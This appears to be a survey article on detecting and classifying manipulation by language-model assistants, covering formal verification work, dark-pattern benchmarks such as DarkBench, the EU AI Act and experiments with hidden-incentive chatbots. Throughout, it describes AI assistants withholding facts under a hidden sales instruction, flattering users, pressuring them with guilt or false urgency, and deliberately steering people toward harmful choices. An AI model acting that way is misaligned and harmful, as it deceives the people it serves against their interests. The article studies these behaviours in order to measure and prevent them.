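# Detecting and classifying manipulation by language-model assistants in information-seeking dialogue, and what formal verification adds

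## What manipulation means when someone is asking for information

Language-model assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that answer questions in ordinary language. People ask them for facts and advice, and companies and clinics can also use them to question people. In both kinds of conversation, one side can steer the other in ways the other does not notice. Research on manipulation tries to define precisely when this has happened, detect it in transcripts and prevent it. Some detectors are statistical and learn from examples what manipulative text looks like. A group of computer scientists centred on Umeå University in Sweden instead translates a conversation into logic and checks the result against a written definition of manipulation.

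In a hypothetical case, a woman asks the assistant on an appliance retailer's website whether she should repair her six-year-old washing machine, which no longer drains. The assistant replies that a technician's visit costs about 180 euros, that machines of this make last nine years on average, and that current models use a third less water. All of this is true. The retailer's product notes, which the assistant can search, also say that the usual cause of this fault is a blocked filter, which the owner can clean in ten minutes. But the retailer has instructed the assistant to favour sales, and the assistant doesn't mention the filter. When she asks whether there is anything else to consider, it tells her that the current discount ends on Sunday, and she orders a new machine.

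### Who asks and who knows

The woman is the *seeker* and the assistant is the *respondent* in an *information-seeking dialogue*, a conversation in which one party tries to get information that the other has. The category comes from *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), by the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, which sorts conversations by the parties' shared goal and each party's own aims. In *Interrogating the Black Box*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and Nieves (2021) point out that this is the only asymmetric type in the taxonomy, meaning that one party knows more about the topic from the start.

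That imbalance means the seeker has to trust the respondent. Formal accounts usually assume a cooperative respondent, who answers as clearly as possible, and a seeker who has no other way to get the information. *Acquiring knowledge from expert agents in a structured argumentation setting* goes further and describes a client program that is always committed to believing the expert's qualified opinion. The woman behaves much like that client. She could look up the price of a technician elsewhere, but she does not think to check because she does not know that the filter exists.

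The assistant can also be the one seeking information. Brännström, Dignum and Nieves (2023), in *A Formal Framework for Deceptive Topic Planning in Information-Seeking Dialogues*, imagine a software assistant that wants to talk with an elderly person about loneliness. The person probably does not want to discuss it, so the assistant begins with the grandchildren and raises loneliness only when the person seems willing. The design imitates how primary-care nurses approach sensitive subjects. Fraudsters can be just as patient. *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (2025) deals with social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over information or access. People could often recognize older attacks by their bad grammar and implausible stories, which language models do not produce.

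In these cases the user holds the information but does not know what the conversation is for. An investigator therefore has to work out the goal behind the order of topics, which is visible in the transcript. When an assistant has slanted its answers, by contrast, much of the evidence lies outside the transcript, among the facts it had but did not mention.

### Persuasion, deception and honest mistakes

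Manipulation is deliberately influencing someone's beliefs or choices in ways hidden from them, with or without false statements. The retailer's assistant fits this definition because its instruction to favour sales makes the influence deliberate, the customer can see neither the instruction nor the omission, and her choice changes.

Persuasion is done openly. If the assistant had told her about the filter, admitted that the shop would rather sell her a new machine, and then argued for replacing the old one because of its age and water use, it would have been trying to persuade her. She could have weighed both its reasons and the shop's interest.

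Deception means causing or trying to cause a false belief. It overlaps with manipulation, but each can occur without the other. If the woman comes away thinking that no cheap repair exists, true statements have given her a false belief, and the exchange was both deceptive and manipulative. An assistant that waits until a customer sounds tired before pressing an offer may change the customer's choice without causing any false belief. A lie that the customer sees through at once is attempted deception, but it has no influence.

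Mistakes can do the same damage as deception without any intent to mislead. If the product notes had contained no entry on the filter, the assistant could have written the same answer in good faith. If it had made up the figure of 180 euros, that would have been a hallucination, meaning invented content that a language model presents as fact. *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification* (Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero, 2026) treats hallucination and self-contradiction as the main reasons why agents that run on language models are "erratic", and adds that hallucinated content can make manipulation worse. Mistakes and manipulation need different remedies, however, because better product notes would fix the honest omission but would not remove the instruction to favour sales. Someone who has only the transcript may be unable to tell which occurred, because the manipulative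 answer and the innocent one can match word for word.

### The conditions for manipulation, and where accounts of it differ

Brännström, Sakama and Nieves (2025), in *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues*, define manipulation as an intentional act that influences someone's beliefs "in a predictable direction". They give three conditions: a change of belief, concealment and intent. They credit these to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* by Carroll and colleagues (2023), Cohen's philosophical article *Manipulation and Deception* (2018), and Leturc and Bonnet's logical study *Reasoning about Manipulation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2022). They treat dishonesty as part of the choice of strategy rather than as a condition, since a speaker can pursue the same change of belief by lying, bluffing or telling the truth selectively.

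The receiver's belief may change gradually. Brännström and colleagues say that earlier logical work dealt with single dishonest acts by a sender, and they see their contribution as following the receiver's belief from one step of the conversation to the next. This matters in the washing machine example because none of the three facts would have settled the purchase alone.

Concealment takes two forms in their account. A speaker can withhold an argument for the other side, as the assistant did with the filter. A speaker can also lead the listener through a chain of steps, each of which the listener accepts, so that the listener never connects the first step with the conclusion it serves. The second form leaves nothing out of the transcript, so a reader who looks only for omissions will miss it.

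Intent is the hardest of the conditions to establish. The running example in the 2025 abstract is based on the case of a man sentenced to nine years for an attempted assassination of Queen Elizabeth II. He had told a chatbot that he thought killing the Queen was his purpose, and the chatbot had called this "very wise". The record does not show what the chatbot believed or intended. Brännström and colleagues class the beliefs of both parties as unobservable and supply them themselves for the worked example, including the chatbot's intention that the man should come to think his plan wise. It is unclear whether a language model has any such beliefs or intentions. Nieves and colleagues note that such a system has "no explicit representation of commitments, beliefs, or intentions" that a verifier could rely on. In the washing-machine case, an investigator could find the intent in the retailer's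 written instruction. Where no such instruction exists, someone has to infer intent from a pattern of behaviour over many conversations, or define manipulation without it.

The Umeå papers do not settle whether manipulation requires intent. The 2025 abstract makes intent a requirement. According to the 2026 paper, verification should also account for influence that a language model exerts "even unintentionally", which would not count as manipulation under the 2025 conditions. The difference may hardly matter to the person being influenced, but it matters a good deal to someone who has to label conversations, because the wider reading covers every misleading answer, including hallucinations.

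The three conditions from 2025 do not mention harm, while the 2026 paper calls for constraints that prevent "harmful cognitive or affective shifts" in the user. This difference affects how to classify the assistant that asks about grandchildren before loneliness. It deliberately hides its goal and influences what the person is willing to say, yet Brännström and colleagues present the delay as protection, on the grounds that a sensitive question at the wrong moment may itself do harm, for instance by violating privacy. A definition without harm puts this assistant in the same class as the fraudster. Adding harm to the definition separates them, but the investigator then needs a view of what is good for the person, which no transcript contains.

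The case also shows that a change of belief is too narrow a test when the assistant is the one asking. In that conversation, the person's willingness to talk changes, but they may end it believing nothing new. The wider wording covers choices as well as beliefs, so it suits information-seeking dialogue better than the condition in the 2025 logic.

### What formal verification is

Formal verification means checking by logical or mathematical proof whether a model of a system meets a precisely stated property. The model lists the states the system can be in and the steps between them, and the property must hold on every path through the model. Suppose a fixed table of rules governed the retailer's assistant, and the property was that the assistant never recommends a purchase before it has named the cheapest known repair. A tester could hold a thousand conversations without a failure, and the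 next could still fail, perhaps because the customer changed the subject halfway through. A verifier would analyze the table of rules itself, and would either prove that the assistant always names the repair before recommending a purchase or find a specific sequence of steps in which it doesn't, which the programmer could then fix.

Aler Tubella and colleagues point out that simulators and test procedures cover only what the developers thought of. Nieves and colleagues see verification as attractive because it offers a mathematical guarantee over all possible behaviours. That guarantee applies only to the formal model of the system, however. Older software agents were suited to verification because their programmers explicitly wrote down the agents' beliefs, goals and permitted moves. A language model is a very large network of learned numbers with no such record. Nieves and colleagues therefore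 propose to verify the conversation instead. They would extract what the assistant asserted, add the rules of the dialogue and the properties that its behaviour must satisfy, and check the whole set for contradictions.

Checking one finished conversation gives a weaker guarantee than the one formal verification is known for, because the result doesn't apply to the next conversation. Nieves and colleagues list exploring all the paths a dialogue could take as a direction for research. Even for the finished conversation, the verdict is reliable only if the extracted statements match what the assistant said.

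### The Umeå publications, 2021 to the present

This line of work goes back at least to *Interrogating the Black Box*, presented at the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS) in 2021. *Interrogating the Black Box* describes a way to check whether a trained system complies with a policy. One program, the investigator, questions the system, called the suspect, and a separate rule decides whether the answers are acceptable. In the paper's example, the suspect is a film recommender, and the policy requires that independently produced action films by female directors lead to recommendations covering at least ten genres. When two similar inputs give conflicting results, the framework treats the results as arguments that attack each other. It can therefore test whether the recommender follows the policy consistently without fixing a pass rate such as 90 per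 cent. The suspect conceals nothing, because its role is to supply all the information the investigator requests.

Over the next two years, the research began to address dishonesty. The publication list of Brännström, then a doctoral student at Umeå, includes a 2022 talk on dialogue models for detecting online grooming, given at a training school in Naples. The 2023 work on deceptive topic planning is a three-page extended abstract from the AAMAS poster session. It gives a method for hiding a goal and closes with the question of whether the same representation could be used to detect such hiding. The poster, *GOAL-hiding Information-seeking dialogues* (2023), describes a possible application, a security agent that would detect the hidden aims of malicious users on social media. A 2023 workshop paper by Vossers, Danelid, Brännström and Nieves takes steps towards detecting deception in multiplayer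 dialogue games.

More work appeared in 2025, in widely varying forms. Brännström, Dignum and Nieves published the goal-hiding framework as a journal article in volume 177 of the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning*. Brännström received a doctorate in May for the thesis *Formal Methods for Verification in Human-Agent Interaction*. The logic of manipulation appeared the same month in another three-page extended abstract at AAMAS, which left the automated analysis of dialogue datasets to future work. In July its co-author Juan Carlos Nieves gave a seminar in Barcelona on the verification of manipulation. According to the published summary (Nieves 2025, in *SORS*), the seminar was to illustrate "through examples" how the approach can detect manipulation. Brännström and Nieves also presented *Formal Verification of Social Engineering in Information-Seeking Dialogues* at a workshop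 of the ESCIM conference in Spain, published as a two-page abstract in the conference's book of abstracts.

Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero published their six-page position paper in the Blue Sky Ideas track of AAMAS in May 2026. Brännström's staff page at Umeå University lists one more journal article by Brännström and Nieves, in volume 200 of the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning*, dated 2027. The entry gives neither title nor subject, so the article is not yet evidence for or against the programme.

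In the position paper, Nieves and colleagues make the strongest claim in the series, that recent research has already demonstrated that "formal verification can detect, classify, and mitigate risky behaviours such as manipulation" when one party is seeking information from another. They cite only the two-page 2025 workshop abstract for this, and in the next sentence they call for extending such techniques to language-model agents in general. Their list of open challenges begins with the need for a reliable way to turn real conversations into formal dialogue states. They also consider empirical studies of how well the formal models fit the behaviour of such agents essential. These statements are compatible only if the demonstration used conversations that someone had already formalized, which would be a much narrower result than the quoted claim suggests.

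The claim to detect, classify and mitigate manipulation also needs different evidence for each part. Detection requires running the method on both manipulative and innocent conversations and reporting how often it confuses them. Classification requires labels that agree with some independent judgement of what the speaker was doing. Mitigation requires a comparison in which people with the safeguard fare better than people without it. How much of this evidence exists, and which conversations it covers, has yet to be established.

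## Deciding which behaviours to look for, and how often models show them

The general conditions for manipulation (a change of belief, concealment and intent) are too abstract to apply to a transcript line by line. Most evaluators therefore list specific behaviours, such as flattering the user or promoting the company's own product, and check each reply for them. Many of these lists build on the idea of a *dark pattern*, or deceptive pattern, a recurring design or conversational move that steers users against their interests or without their awareness. The term comes from web design, where it covers tricks such as hidden opt-outs.

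### Where the lists come from

The behaviours on a list depend largely on where its compilers start. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) starts with the incentives of a company that sells chatbot subscriptions. Such a company gains when users keep talking and think well of its product, so the list includes false friendship and bias towards the company's own models. The researchers experimented with nine patterns and kept six.

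*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) took categories from earlier research and tested them against 482 incidents in two public databases of AI failures. This added six behaviours, including chatbots that pose as licensed therapists and chatbots that suddenly ask about a user's private life. The final list has eleven behaviours in five groups, which concern engagement, beliefs, privacy, decisions and transparency. But incident databases record only what somebody noticed, so they would miss the case of a customer who never learns about the blocked filter.

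The longest list, from the American nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, has 37 patterns. To compile it for *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) collected existing taxonomies from across design research and dropped the patterns that do not apply to chatbots. Some of the 37, such as making an account hard to delete, are features of the product around the chatbot, so an evaluator who has only transcripts cannot check for them.

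Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, classify deceptive replies along three dimensions instead of naming tricks. (The lead authors of the two Shi papers are different people.) One dimension is what the false belief is about, such as the outside world, the model's own confidence or the source of a claim. Another is the mechanism, which can be fabrication, omission of something relevant, or *pragmatic distortion*, their term for misleading with true statements through framing and emphasis.

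The remaining dimension is how far the model was pursuing a goal. In an example from Shi, Zhang and colleagues, a model tells a user that strong clinical evidence shows a supplement treats anxiety. The model may lack the facts and produce a plausible sentence. It may have mixed evidence but agree with the user because its training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. Shi, Zhang and colleagues count all three cases as deception and treat the explanation as a separate empirical question. This helps people labelling transcripts, who can record that a reply misleads before anyone has established intent.

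### One reply, four lists

The washing-machine conversation shows how much the choice of list matters. Three things in it might earn a label.

| List | The missing filter | The Sunday deadline | The hidden sales instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kran and colleagues | No category | No category | Brand bias, on a generous reading |
| Shi, Xiao and colleagues | No category | No category | Brand favouritism |
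| Joshi and colleagues | Selective framing | Pressured selling | Disguised ads |
| Shi, Zhang and colleagues | Omission | Pragmatic distortion, if it creates a false belief | Concealed objective |

Despite its name, DarkBench's "sneaking" category does not cover the missing filter, because it applies only when a model changes the meaning of the user's own text while rephrasing or summarizing it. Kran and colleagues also left out false urgency, reasoning that language models do not generally use countdowns or time-limited offers. That may be true of a general chatbot, but a shop's assistant can mention a deadline whenever the shop has a sale.

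The list by Joshi and colleagues covers all three elements, but it also covers a lot of ordinary conversation. Their "selective framing" includes any emphasis or omission that shapes perception, and they concede that no chatbot can present every perspective in every answer. An evaluator using this label can't distinguish a harmful omission from a short answer without also deciding what the person needed to know.

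The lists also differ on how they treat questions the assistant asks the user. DarkBench has no category for extracting information. Shi, Xiao and colleagues include unprompted questions about intimate matters and profiling users from what they say without telling them. Joshi and colleagues include "privacy Zuckering", which means prompting people to share more than they intended. When Joshi and colleagues asked about furniture for a particular design style, ChatGPT and Claude asked for room dimensions, existing furniture and a budget. A human shop assistant would ask the same things, and Joshi and colleagues accept that such questions can be helpful. These labels also apply to single moves, so they would miss an assistant that gradually moves from asking about grandchildren to asking about loneliness.

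### What DarkBench measured

DarkBench is a set of 660 test prompts, spread over six categories:

- **Brand bias** means making the chatbot's own company or model look better than its rivals. A typical prompt asks for the best chatbot available today.
- **User retention** means fostering a sense of friendship. In one prompt, a lonely user asks the chatbot to be a friend.
- **Sycophancy** means being even slightly untruthful in order to reinforce the user's views, for instance when a user argues that the Earth is flat.
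- **Anthropomorphization** means suggesting that the chatbot is a person. One prompt asks whether it considers itself empathetic.
- **Harmful generation** means producing dangerous content, such as a persuasive essay by a fictional doctor in favour of starvation diets.
- **Sneaking** means altering a user's opinion while correcting or summarizing it.

Kran and colleagues wrote the first prompts for each category by hand, choosing questions meant to draw out the behaviour. They then used language models to generate more prompts from these examples, reviewed the results and reworded some of them. Each of 14 models answered every prompt once, with its randomness setting at zero, which produced 9,240 exchanges of one prompt and one answer.

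GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then acted as LLM judges (language models that label another model's output) and decided whether each answer showed the pattern. The rates for individual models below are percentages based on GPT-4o's judgements, and the last three rows compare the judges.

| Model | All | Brand bias | User retention | Sycophancy | Anthropo-morphization | Harmful generation | Sneaking |
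|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 | 10 | 77 | 4 | 16 | 22 | 85 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 32 | 21 | 54 | 3 | 8 | 23 | 81 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 33 | 21 | 84 | 1 | 14 | 15 | 66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 22 | 41 | 3 | 1 | 32 | 84 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 56 | 25 | 78 | 16 | 64 | 62 | 91 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 53 | 41 | 91 | 14 | 43 | 38 | 94 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48 | 31 | 83 | 7 | 34 | 37 | 94 |
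| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61 | 31 | 95 | 26 | 66 | 85 | 62 |
| GPT-4 | 49 | 64 | 65 | 9 | 13 | 71 | 72 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48 | 49 | 75 | 10 | 18 | 69 | 69 |
| GPT-4o | 55 | 63 | 84 | 16 | 33 | 80 | 52 |
| Llama 3 70B | 61 | 26 | 97 | 24 | 60 | 68 | 90 |
| Mistral 7B | 59 | 1 | 93 | 32 | 50 | 86 | 90 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 56 | 8 | 65 | 23 | 76 | 85 | 77 |
| Average, GPT-4o as judge | 48 | 29 | 77 | 13 | 35 | 55 | 79 |
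| Average, Gemini as judge | 43 | 19 | 73 | 8 | 40 | 50 | 66 |
| Average, Claude as judge | 32 | 15 | 49 | 4 | 18 | 56 | 49 |

People usually quote DarkBench's average rate as 48 per cent, which matches GPT-4o's verdicts. When Claude judges the same answers, the average falls to 32 per cent. The ranking of the models varies less between judges than the rates do. All three judges gave the four Claude models the lowest overall rates, and models from the same company generally scored close together. Kran and colleagues suggest that the rates may reflect each developer's policies and attitude to safety, though similar training data could also explain why a company's models score alike.

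Three people labelled 1,680 of the exchanges to check the judges. The judges agreed with them almost perfectly on harmful generation, but much less on sneaking and brand bias. GPT-4o's scores on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, were 0.96, 0.42 and 0.44 respectively.

The agreement figures also give an estimate of how often the human labellers marked an answer as showing a dark pattern. If they marked a share *h* of the answers, GPT-4o marked 96 per cent of those, or 0.96*h*, and missed 0.04*h*. The answers that both marked made up 71 per cent of those that at least one marked, so at least one marked about 1.35*h*, and GPT-4o alone marked 0.35*h*. The two sides disagreed on 14 per cent of all answers, so 0.35*h* + 0.04*h* = 0.14, and *h* is about 36 per cent. The same calculation for the other two judges gives 34 and 35 per cent. On this estimate, people saw dark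 patterns in roughly a third of the answers, and the usual headline figure is too high.

The prompts were adversarial, and Kran and colleagues describe the models' behaviour as expected under those conditions, so even a third is not an estimate of how many ordinary conversations contain manipulation. Several categories also count behaviour that hides nothing. A model that writes the starvation essay has done what the user asked, and so may a model that offers a lonely user some warmth. Yet *AI Watchdog* (2026), a work on protecting users from manipulative chatbots, cites the finding of dark patterns in "roughly half of conversations" as a sign that such behaviour is common.

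DarkBench also leaves out most of what made the washing-machine answer manipulative. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test the private instructions that companies give their chatbots, and that access to documents or tools might change the results. The retailer's assistant had a private instruction and product notes. Its influence also built up over two answers, whereas DarkBench covers only one.

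### Newer models and newer tests

None of the 14 models DarkBench tested is newer than June 2024, so its percentages do not describe the assistants that people use at the end of 2026. Some later work measures how well models recognize manipulation in text. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 70B, which are no newer than DarkBench's models. Average accuracy was 84.3 per cent for cases of physical harm and 71.4 per cent for harm to a person's autonomy, the lowest of the categories. A model can recognize manipulation in someone else's words and still produce it, so these scores do not measure how often models manipulate.

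More recent figures exist for companion apps, which offer friendship or romance rather than information. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by De Freitas and colleagues of what happens when users of apps such as Replika and Character.AI try to say goodbye. In 37 per cent of cases, the chatbot tried to keep them talking by appealing to guilt or the fear of missing out. The 37 patterns come with illustrations rather than measured rates. Luria told 404 Media that dark patterns shape interactions with all the major chatbot interfaces, but the report presents its test conversations as demonstrations of how a pattern can look, and warns that responses may vary between sessions and models.

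Researchers have begun to design tests closer to real advice. *CogManip* (2026) uses conversations of several turns because most safety benchmarks rely on a single turn. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (November 2026) deals with assistants that exploit customers' vulnerabilities to serve a hidden goal, which is very close to the retailer's case. But the older figures are still in use, and *AI Watchdog* was still using DarkBench's in August 2026.

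### What users notice and what they accept

An LLM judge decides whether a reply fits a category, not whether a reader would object to it. Shi, Xiao and colleagues interviewed 34 adults, all under 30 and regular users of language models, about eleven short conversations. Each conversation came with two possible replies, one containing a dark pattern and one neutral. Without revealing this, the interviewers asked whether anything felt manipulative. They then explained the pattern to anyone who had noticed nothing, and asked which reply each person preferred.

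Participants noticed some patterns much more often than others. Thirty-one of the 34 objected when a chatbot playing a Disney princess turned sexual with a 14-year-old. Just as many noticed when a chatbot answered a question about the best light for falling asleep with a list of Amazon products and prices. Only 19 noticed needless length, 17 noticed excessive flattery and 15 noticed that a chatbot did not disclose the source of material it used.

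People missed patterns that resembled normal service. They mistook padding for thoroughness and flattery for politeness, and many ignored the rest of a reply if it contained the answer they wanted. In one conversation, the chatbot congratulated a user who had stopped taking medication. One participant found this "heart-warming" and felt deceived only after comparing it with the neutral reply, which advised seeing a doctor.

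The study counted 310 cases in which participants recognized the pattern, and in 57 of them they still preferred the manipulative reply. One participant found the Amazon links sensible and convenient, and another welcomed a summary of a paywalled article while admitting that the practice might be bad for society. If manipulation is defined by users' objections, these replies would not qualify, though they might under a definition based on concealed influence.

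Shi, Xiao and colleagues count 310 recognized cases, which is 83 per cent of all 374 comparisons, but they also report that the average participant recognized about 7.5 of the eleven patterns, or 68 per cent. The larger figure may include people who recognized a pattern only after the interviewer explained it. The preference results for flattery, for example, cover 25 people, although only 17 had noticed it.

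Both figures are probably higher than they would be in daily life, because the neutral reply was there for comparison. The woman with the broken washing machine would have spotted the omission at once if she had seen a second answer that mentioned the filter. The Amazon list was also visible. If a sponsor paid for an assistant to recommend one lamp over another, the assistant could do so in a short, plausible answer that showed no sign of the bias.

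### Selective truth and hidden sponsorship

Omission and true but misleading framing matter a great deal when people ask for information, but tests cover them poorly. Shi, Zhang and colleagues examined 50 benchmarks for deception and related failures. All of them tested fabrication, but only nine tested omission. Three touched on misleading framing, none as its main subject. A fact-checker would pass the washing-machine answer because every statement in it is correct.

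The shortage exists because omission and misleading framing are harder to test for than fabrication. To test for fabrication, an evaluator needs to know what is true. To test for omission, the evaluator must also decide what the model should have mentioned, and to test for misleading framing, they must judge what a reader would infer. Shi, Zhang and colleagues propose adding a parallel version to existing factual tests to check whether the model reports all the relevant facts and frames them fairly. They also recommend varying the model's incentives and checking separately that it can give the accurate answer.

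To test the retailer's assistant this way, an evaluator would put an entry about the filter in the product notes and ask the customer's question many times, with and without the instruction to favour sales. The evaluator would also ask directly about the usual cause of the fault, to check whether the assistant can find the entry. If it can, and it mentions the filter much less often under the sales instruction, that is good evidence that the instruction caused the omission.

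Hidden sponsorship is even harder to detect from the conversation, because payment need not leave a trace in the text. Kran and colleagues say that their brand-bias category covers disguised advertising, but they mean a chatbot promoting its own maker, so the category excludes paid promotion of another company's product. "Brand favouritism" is wider and includes any promotion that may reflect undisclosed commercial influence, though the person applying the label still has to guess whether there was any.

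Joshi and colleagues describe the same difficulty with real recommendations. When ChatGPT suggests a product, the user cannot tell whether the suggestion comes from their own history, general search results, an affiliate deal or incentives built into the model. OpenAI has since announced advertising in the free versions of ChatGPT, which makes the question more pressing. An evaluator could answer it only with the company's contracts, instructions and ranking rules, or with a controlled test that changes only the sponsor.

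### The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative uses of AI. Kran and colleagues refer to recital 29, a passage in the Act's explanatory preamble, when they write that the Act prohibits manipulative techniques. The article itself is narrower, because a practice has to meet every one of these conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. A retailer that runs an assistant on its website uses one.
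2. The system deploys subliminal techniques that work beyond a person's consciousness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Withholding the cheap repair in order to sell a machine could qualify.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The customer could not weigh a repair she did not know about.
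4. It thereby causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken. With the missing fact, she would probably have cleaned the filter.
5. This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to. The price of an unnecessary washing machine would probably not be enough.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Since 2 August 2025, companies that break it have faced fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission published guidelines on the Act's prohibitions in February 2025, but they do not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the article means.

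The Commission thinks "purposefully" can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques in training, even if nobody intended it to manipulate. It is more lenient towards hallucinations, particularly where the provider has warned users about the system's limits and built in safeguards. Open persuasion falls outside the ban, and under recital 29, common and lawful commercial practices, including advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The Commission judges whether harm is significant by factors such as its severity, the number and vulnerability of the people affected, and whether it can be reversed.

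Most of the behaviours on the four lists would therefore not meet the test by themselves. Padding, flattery, claims to have feelings, undisclosed sources and promotion of a twenty-dollar lamp rarely lead to significant harm. Praising a user for stopping medication, or giving medical advice while claiming a therapist's licence, is more likely to meet the test, but a regulator would still have to show that the reply influenced a decision and that the decision caused, or was likely to cause, harm. A DarkBench label does not establish either link, because no real user received the answer or acted on it.

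The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits traders such as the retailer from leaving out material information that the average consumer needs, or hiding the commercial intent of a practice, where this is likely to change a purchase. It fits the missing filter and the hidden sponsor better than the AI Act does because it does not require significant harm.

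## Testing whether people are influenced

A label such as "brand bias" or "appeal to guilt" describes what a model wrote. Researchers need human participants to find out whether the text changed anyone's mind. A reader may ignore an appeal to guilt but change what she buys after reading a calm, accurate paragraph.

### How an experiment measures influence

To test whether the retailer's assistant influences its customers, researchers could ask each participant to rate a statement such as "Buying a new machine is my best option" from 0 to 100, both before and after talking to the assistant. The difference between the two ratings is the belief shift.

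A shift alone does not show that the assistant steered anyone. People think a question over as they discuss it, and some would give a different number the second time anyway. Researchers therefore randomly assign participants to different versions of the assistant. One version is a neutral control, instructed to give balanced help. Another has a hidden incentive, a private instruction to steer the user towards a particular outcome. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, temperament and prior opinions, so if their average shifts differ by more than chance would explain, the version of the assistant caused the difference.

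The following numbers are invented. Three groups receive different replies about the broken washing machine, and everyone in a group gives the same ratings to keep the arithmetic simple. A detector also checks each reply for emotional pressure.

| Reply | Before | After | Shift | Shift relative to neutral | Detector's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: mentions the blocked filter and the price of a new machine | 50 | 30 | −20 | – | Not manipulative |
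| Mentions the filter, but adds that a good parent would not risk a flooded kitchen | 50 | 30 | −20 | 0 | Manipulative |
| Leaves out the filter, and every statement is true | 50 | 65 | +15 | +35 | Not manipulative |

The detector flags the reply about good parents, which moved nobody compared with the neutral reply, and passes the reply that omits the filter, which moved everyone by 35 points. Both labels are defensible as descriptions of the wording, since only the first reply applies emotional pressure, but both are wrong as a guide to influence. Without the neutral group, the omission would seem to have moved people by only 15 points.

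A failed attempt to manipulate someone may still be objectionable. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *process harm*, the wrong of trying to get around someone's reasoning, from *outcome harm*, which requires the attempt to succeed and leave the person worse off. The remark about good parents would count as process harm. Under the Umeå group's 2025 conditions, which include a change of belief, it would be only attempted manipulation.

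### Advice from an assistant with a hidden goal

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested 233 people on decisions much like the washing-machine purchase. About half considered three purchases: a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online shop for clothes. The others considered three emotional problems: low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. The participants played a hypothetical user whose question the researchers had written in advance.

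Each scenario had four options, one that the researchers had designed to be the best and three that were harmful. In the purchase scenarios, the harmful options were a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist, a product over the user's budget and one with a low initial price but a costly subscription. In the emotional scenarios, they were withdrawal, venting and self-blame. Participants rated all four options on a 10-point scale, discussed them with an assistant for at least ten turns and rated them again.

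All the assistants ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The neutral one had instructions to serve the user's interests. A second had a hidden goal of scoring points, with 100 for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. A third had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

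| Share of decisions, in per cent | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28 | 61 | 60 |
| Purchases: ended with the best option | 48 | 15 | 16 |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 13 | 42 | 41 |
| Emotional problems: ended with the best option | 66 | 37 | 40 |

The rows for the best option combine people who switched to it with people who preferred it from the start. The abstract gives slightly different rates for two of the purchase groups (62.3 per cent with the hidden goal and 35.8 per cent with the neutral assistant), but the figures here come from the paper's detailed results.

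Even with the neutral assistant, people chose a harmful option in more than a quarter of purchase decisions, so the hidden goal accounts for about 33 of the 61 percentage points. The effect is still substantial, with a Cohen's *h* (a measure of how far apart two percentages are) of 0.68 for both purchases and emotional problems. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The tests behind these comparisons treat every decision as independent, although each person made three, so the results look somewhat more certain than they are. A separate mixed-effects model, which can allow for repeated answers from one person, also found a strong effect.

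Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied general beliefs instead of choices between products. Their study, known as PUPPET, had 1,035 participants from the United States and the United Kingdom. Each participant picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For investing, the statement was that putting in more money is generally beneficial, even when the risk is high. Participants then discussed their question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the statement again.

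In four of the six conditions, the model had a hidden incentive. The harmful incentives were to make the user dependent on the chatbot, to put productivity before well-being, to extract personal data, to promote spending and to push a preferred worldview. Each had a prosocial counterpart, such as pointing to cheaper alternatives instead of promoting spending. In the other two conditions, a neutral assistant gave balanced advice.

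Half of the conditions were personalized. In these, the model received a profile of the participant that included details such as work, income, personality, moral values and life goals. It had to tailor its replies to the participant without revealing that it had the profile. In the generic conditions, it was told not to use anything it knew about the user.

The researchers also gave the model tactics in all four hidden-incentive conditions. At each turn, the software drew three at random from a list of 17, and the model could use one or none. The list included fear, guilt, flattery, false scarcity, appeals to experts and pressure to follow the crowd.

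| Average shift on the 100-point scale | Personalized | Generic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful hidden incentive | +10.38 | +9.70 |
| Prosocial hidden incentive | −0.36 | −2.77 |
| Neutral assistant | −0.50 | +3.45 |

For the hidden incentives, a positive number means that people moved in the direction the model was pushing. The neutral assistant pushed neither way, so a positive number in its row presumably means that people moved towards the statement.

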